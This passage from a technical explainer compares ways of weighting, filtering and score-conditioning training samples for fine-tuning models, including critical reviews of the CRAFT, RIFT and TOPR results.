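For a fixed effective sample size, the weights that give the highest mean grade are zero below some threshold and rise in a straight line above it. Giving 4s a weight of 1 and 5s a weight of 2 fits this pattern, with the line starting from zero at 3, so no other weights give a higher mean at the same effective sample size. A developer who already has a filter can therefore get much of the benefit of the grades by duplicating the best examples.

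Adding importance weights lets repeated updates keep increasing the share of 5s, because the reward now distinguishes them from 4s. After the first stage has made the two grades equally common, the next update changes the ratio of 4s to 5s to 1 to 2, then the following one to 1 to 4, until in theory only 5s remain.

Qin and Springenberg tested the graded version only on simulated control tasks. They kept the top 10% of recorded attempts, counted those in the top 5% twice and those in the top 2% three times, and fine-tuned a small network that had first learned to imitate all the attempts. With these weights, the effective sample size was about 83% of the number of accepted attempts. The table gives average scores for three simulated robots with each kind of data, and the score for one maze task.

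| Data | Top 10%, trained from scratch | Top 10%, fine-tuned | With grades | With grades and importance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts of mixed quality | 59.7 | 57.6 | 63.5 | 67.2 |
| Expert attempts | 104.3 | 104.2 | 103.6 | 104.2 |
| Maze | 62.8 | 59.7 | 60.7 | 63.1 |

Grades helped where the attempts varied in quality and made almost no difference among expert attempts, which differ little from one another. The results don't support Qin and Springenberg's claim that the graded version clearly outperforms both forms of plain filtering on all tasks. On one expert dataset, the graded version scored 109.5 and filtered SFT scored 111.2. In the maze, the graded version scored lower than training from scratch on the top 10%. Scores typically varied by 3 to 9 points between runs, so most of the individual differences could be due to chance.

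The gain was larger on a robot-kitchen task. The model first learned from a set of partly successful attempts, then trained on a small set of the highest-scoring ones. Plain SFT reached 45.6, grades raised this to 58.2, and importance weights raised it to 61.8. These scores are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of 4 to 8.5 points.

### Weighting by advantage

An advantage is a score minus the average score for the same prompt or situation. High scores can partly reflect easy prompts, and weighting by advantage corrects for this by giving a 4 more weight on a prompt that averages 2 than on one that averages 4. If the responses come from a stronger model, this is advantage-weighted distillation, in which a student imitates its teacher's better answers more than its ordinary ones. Subtracting the average has no effect if the weights are exponential and rescaled separately for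 each prompt, so advantages matter only when a developer rescales over the whole batch or uses linear weights.

The average has to be estimated, and a poor estimate can outweigh the benefit of using the grades. Qin and Springenberg list results from other work for AWAC and IQL, which both imitate recorded actions with exponential advantage weights but estimate the advantages differently. On attempts of mixed quality, AWAC averaged 34.9 and IQL 70.9, compared with 59.7 for imitating the top 10%. On expert attempts, imitating the top 10% averaged 104.3, ahead of both AWAC (57.7) and IQL (95.9). For language models, averaging the grades of several responses to the same prompt gives an estimate without a separate value model.

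*CRAFT* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combines advantage weights with a filter to train diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps. It starts with 10,000 prompts and several rewritten versions of each. The model generates images for all of them, and three reward models score every image against the original prompt.

The strictest filter keeps a group of images only if at least one image from a rewritten prompt beats the image from the original prompt on all three scores. Sun and colleagues then combine the scores with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and train on the highest-scoring images. Each image counts in proportion to its advantage, which is its combined score minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

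The filter removes prompts where rewriting didn't help, and the weights rank the images within each remaining group. Advantages alone can't replace the filter, because the best of four poor images still has a positive advantage.

Sun and colleagues report that training on 100 images beat preference-based methods that used thousands of image pairs, and was 11 to 220 times faster. The 100 images were filtered from tens of thousands, so the size of the training set understates the total effort. One of the main evaluation measures, HPS v2.1, also made up 40% of the combined score used in the filter. The method led on ImageReward and MPS as well, and these results are better evidence because neither measure was used in the selection. The main comparisons test the whole method against preference-based training, so they don't show how much the weights add to the filter.

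### Training with the score as an input

A developer can also keep every response without weighting them by labelling each with its score during training, then asking the model for a 5 when using it. This is the main method in *Decision Transformer*. Like filtering, it can teach the model to imitate responses that scored well by luck.

If both fit their training data perfectly, a model trained with the score as an input and asked for a 5 produces the same distribution as a model trained with a cutoff of 5. In the five-grade example, however, the cutoff leaves only 100 of 1,000 responses for training, while training with the score as an input uses all 1,000. The model can then learn from the lower-graded responses about the subject and about what separates a 5 from a 4. The developer can also choose which grade to ask for after training.

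The method fails if the model learns to ignore the label. A model that ignored it completely would answer a request for a 5 with the same mixture of responses as before, averaging 3.0. Asking for a score above any in the training data is also risky, since no example shows what such a response should look like. In ReST's comparison of losses for translation, the method brought no notable improvement.

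### Why negative weights are dangerous

Labels let the model learn from rejected responses as examples of low-scoring output. A more direct approach gives rejected responses negative weights, so that training lowers their probability, but the loss then has no lower limit. With a weight of −1, the loss on a response is −4.6 when its probability is 0.01 and −13.8 when its probability is 0.000001. Training can keep reducing the loss this way even if this damages everything else the model has learned.

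Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, describe this as an exploding gradient, since the derivative of log π with respect to π is 1/π. But training changes π only through the logits, the raw scores from which the model calculates its probabilities. If a response is a single choice, the gradient with respect to its logit has size 1 − π, which never exceeds 1 but doesn't fade as π falls.

For rejected responses, RIFT replaces the log-probability with the probability itself. A rejected response with a reward of −0.2 adds 0.2 · π(y) to the loss, and this term can't go below zero. The size of the gradient with respect to the logit, before multiplying by the size of the reward, becomes π(1 − π).

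| Probability of the rejected response | Push with log π | Push with π |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Accepted responses keep the logarithm because its strong push on improbable responses helps the model learn good answers that it rarely writes.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* introduces TOPR, which treats accepted responses the same way but multiplies each rejected response's push by min(π(y)/π₀(y), 1). If the starting model wrote a wrong answer with probability 0.02 and training has lowered this to 0.005, the push falls to a quarter of its original strength. At 0.0002, it is a hundredth. The paper proves that this bounds the objective and that any fixed minimum above zero on the multiplier would leave it unbounded.

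TOPR and RIFT differ greatly for long responses, though they look similar. TOPR divides the response's probability by its probability at the start of training, so the multiplier begins at 1 regardless of length. RIFT uses the probability alone. If a rejected solution has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, its total probability is about 7 in ten billion, so by the printed formula it would have almost no effect on training. A version that averaged over tokens would avoid this problem.

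### What the rejected samples add

TOPR's experiments mostly used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on GSM8K. The model wrote 16 solutions to each of 7,473 problems and was trained on them once, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Plain REINFORCE with unbounded negative weights improved at first, then collapsed into mostly unreadable answers. Training on only the correct solutions was stable but ended well below TOPR on both GSM8K and MATH. TOPR's advantage came mainly from problems the model had rarely or never solved.

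To find the best balance between correct and wrong answers, the researchers subtracted a constant c from all rewards. A correct answer then has weight 1 − c, and a wrong one has weight 1 + c in the opposite direction. If half the answers are correct and c is 0.6, correct answers carry 20% of the total weight. At c = −1, they carry all of it, which is the same as filtering out the wrong answers. Accuracy peaked when correct answers carried 10% to 20% of the weight, and fell markedly once they carried more than half.

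The choice of samples can also provide the balance. In a test over several rounds, the researchers drew 64 solutions to each problem, kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. This method reached 79.6% on GSM8K, compared with 75.4% for drawing at random from all the solutions. It worked less well in early rounds on MATH, where the model had few correct solutions and needed all of them.

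RIFT's experiments put much less weight on failures. The reward is +1 for a correct answer and −0.2 for a wrong one, so the experiments test the value of rejected samples but not of grades. The models wrote eight solutions to each of 3,000 MATH problems. The table gives the average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks before training, after rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the correct solutions, and after RIFT on all the solutions.

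| Model | Correct solutions in the pool | Before training | Rejection sampling | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 66.4% | 22.5 | 25.6 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 70.6% | 29.0 | 45.8 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.9% | 29.5 | 42.4 | 44.3 |

RIFT led in every row, and also when the problems came from another collection, NuminaMath. But rejection-sampling fine-tuning used a learning rate of 0.00001, five times RIFT's 0.000002, and ran in different training software. Too high a learning rate can damage a model that already does well, and one result is consistent with this. A distilled reasoning model that averaged 43.0 before training fell to 37.9 after rejection-sampling fine-tuning, but only to 42.8 after DPO, which learns from pairs of responses and used the lower rate.

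The largest gap, 11.4 points for the smallest model, also depends on a strangely low baseline. The same model reached 35.9 after rejection-sampling fine-tuning on NuminaMath, even though it had fewer accepted solutions to train on, and RIFT led by only 1.8 points there. Changing the negative reward from −0.2 to −0.5 or −0.8 moved RIFT's average only between 36.8 and 37.5, which is within the variation between runs. That could mean the method is robust, as Liu and colleagues conclude, or that the rejected samples had little effect. A reward of zero for wrong answers would turn RIFT into rejection-sampling fine-tuning, so testing that setting at the same learning rate would show whether the rejected samples matter.

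The paper's first version has errors in its second set of results, which counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds. The row for rejection-sampling fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH has the same figures as the single-attempt row for Qwen3-1.7B, so the reported lead of 19.1 points there is meaningless. One row for an untrained model is also copied from the single-attempt table.

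TOPR and RIFT recommend nearly opposite balances of correct and wrong answers. In RIFT's run with the smallest model, correct answers carried about 91% of the total weight, far above the 10% to 20% that worked best for TOPR. TOPR's comparison with training only on correct answers is more convincing than RIFT's, because the purpose of the test was to remove the wrong answers and the researchers describe no other change.

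Both tests reuse a fixed pool of samples, and wrong answers may matter less when the model keeps generating new samples. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied that setting in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* and found that a version of RAFT trained only on correct answers performed competitively with GRPO, which also uses wrong answers. In their experiments, GRPO's main advantage over simpler reinforcement learning came from ignoring prompts where every answer was wrong, rather than from rescaling rewards. A plain filter also drops those prompts, since none of their responses pass.
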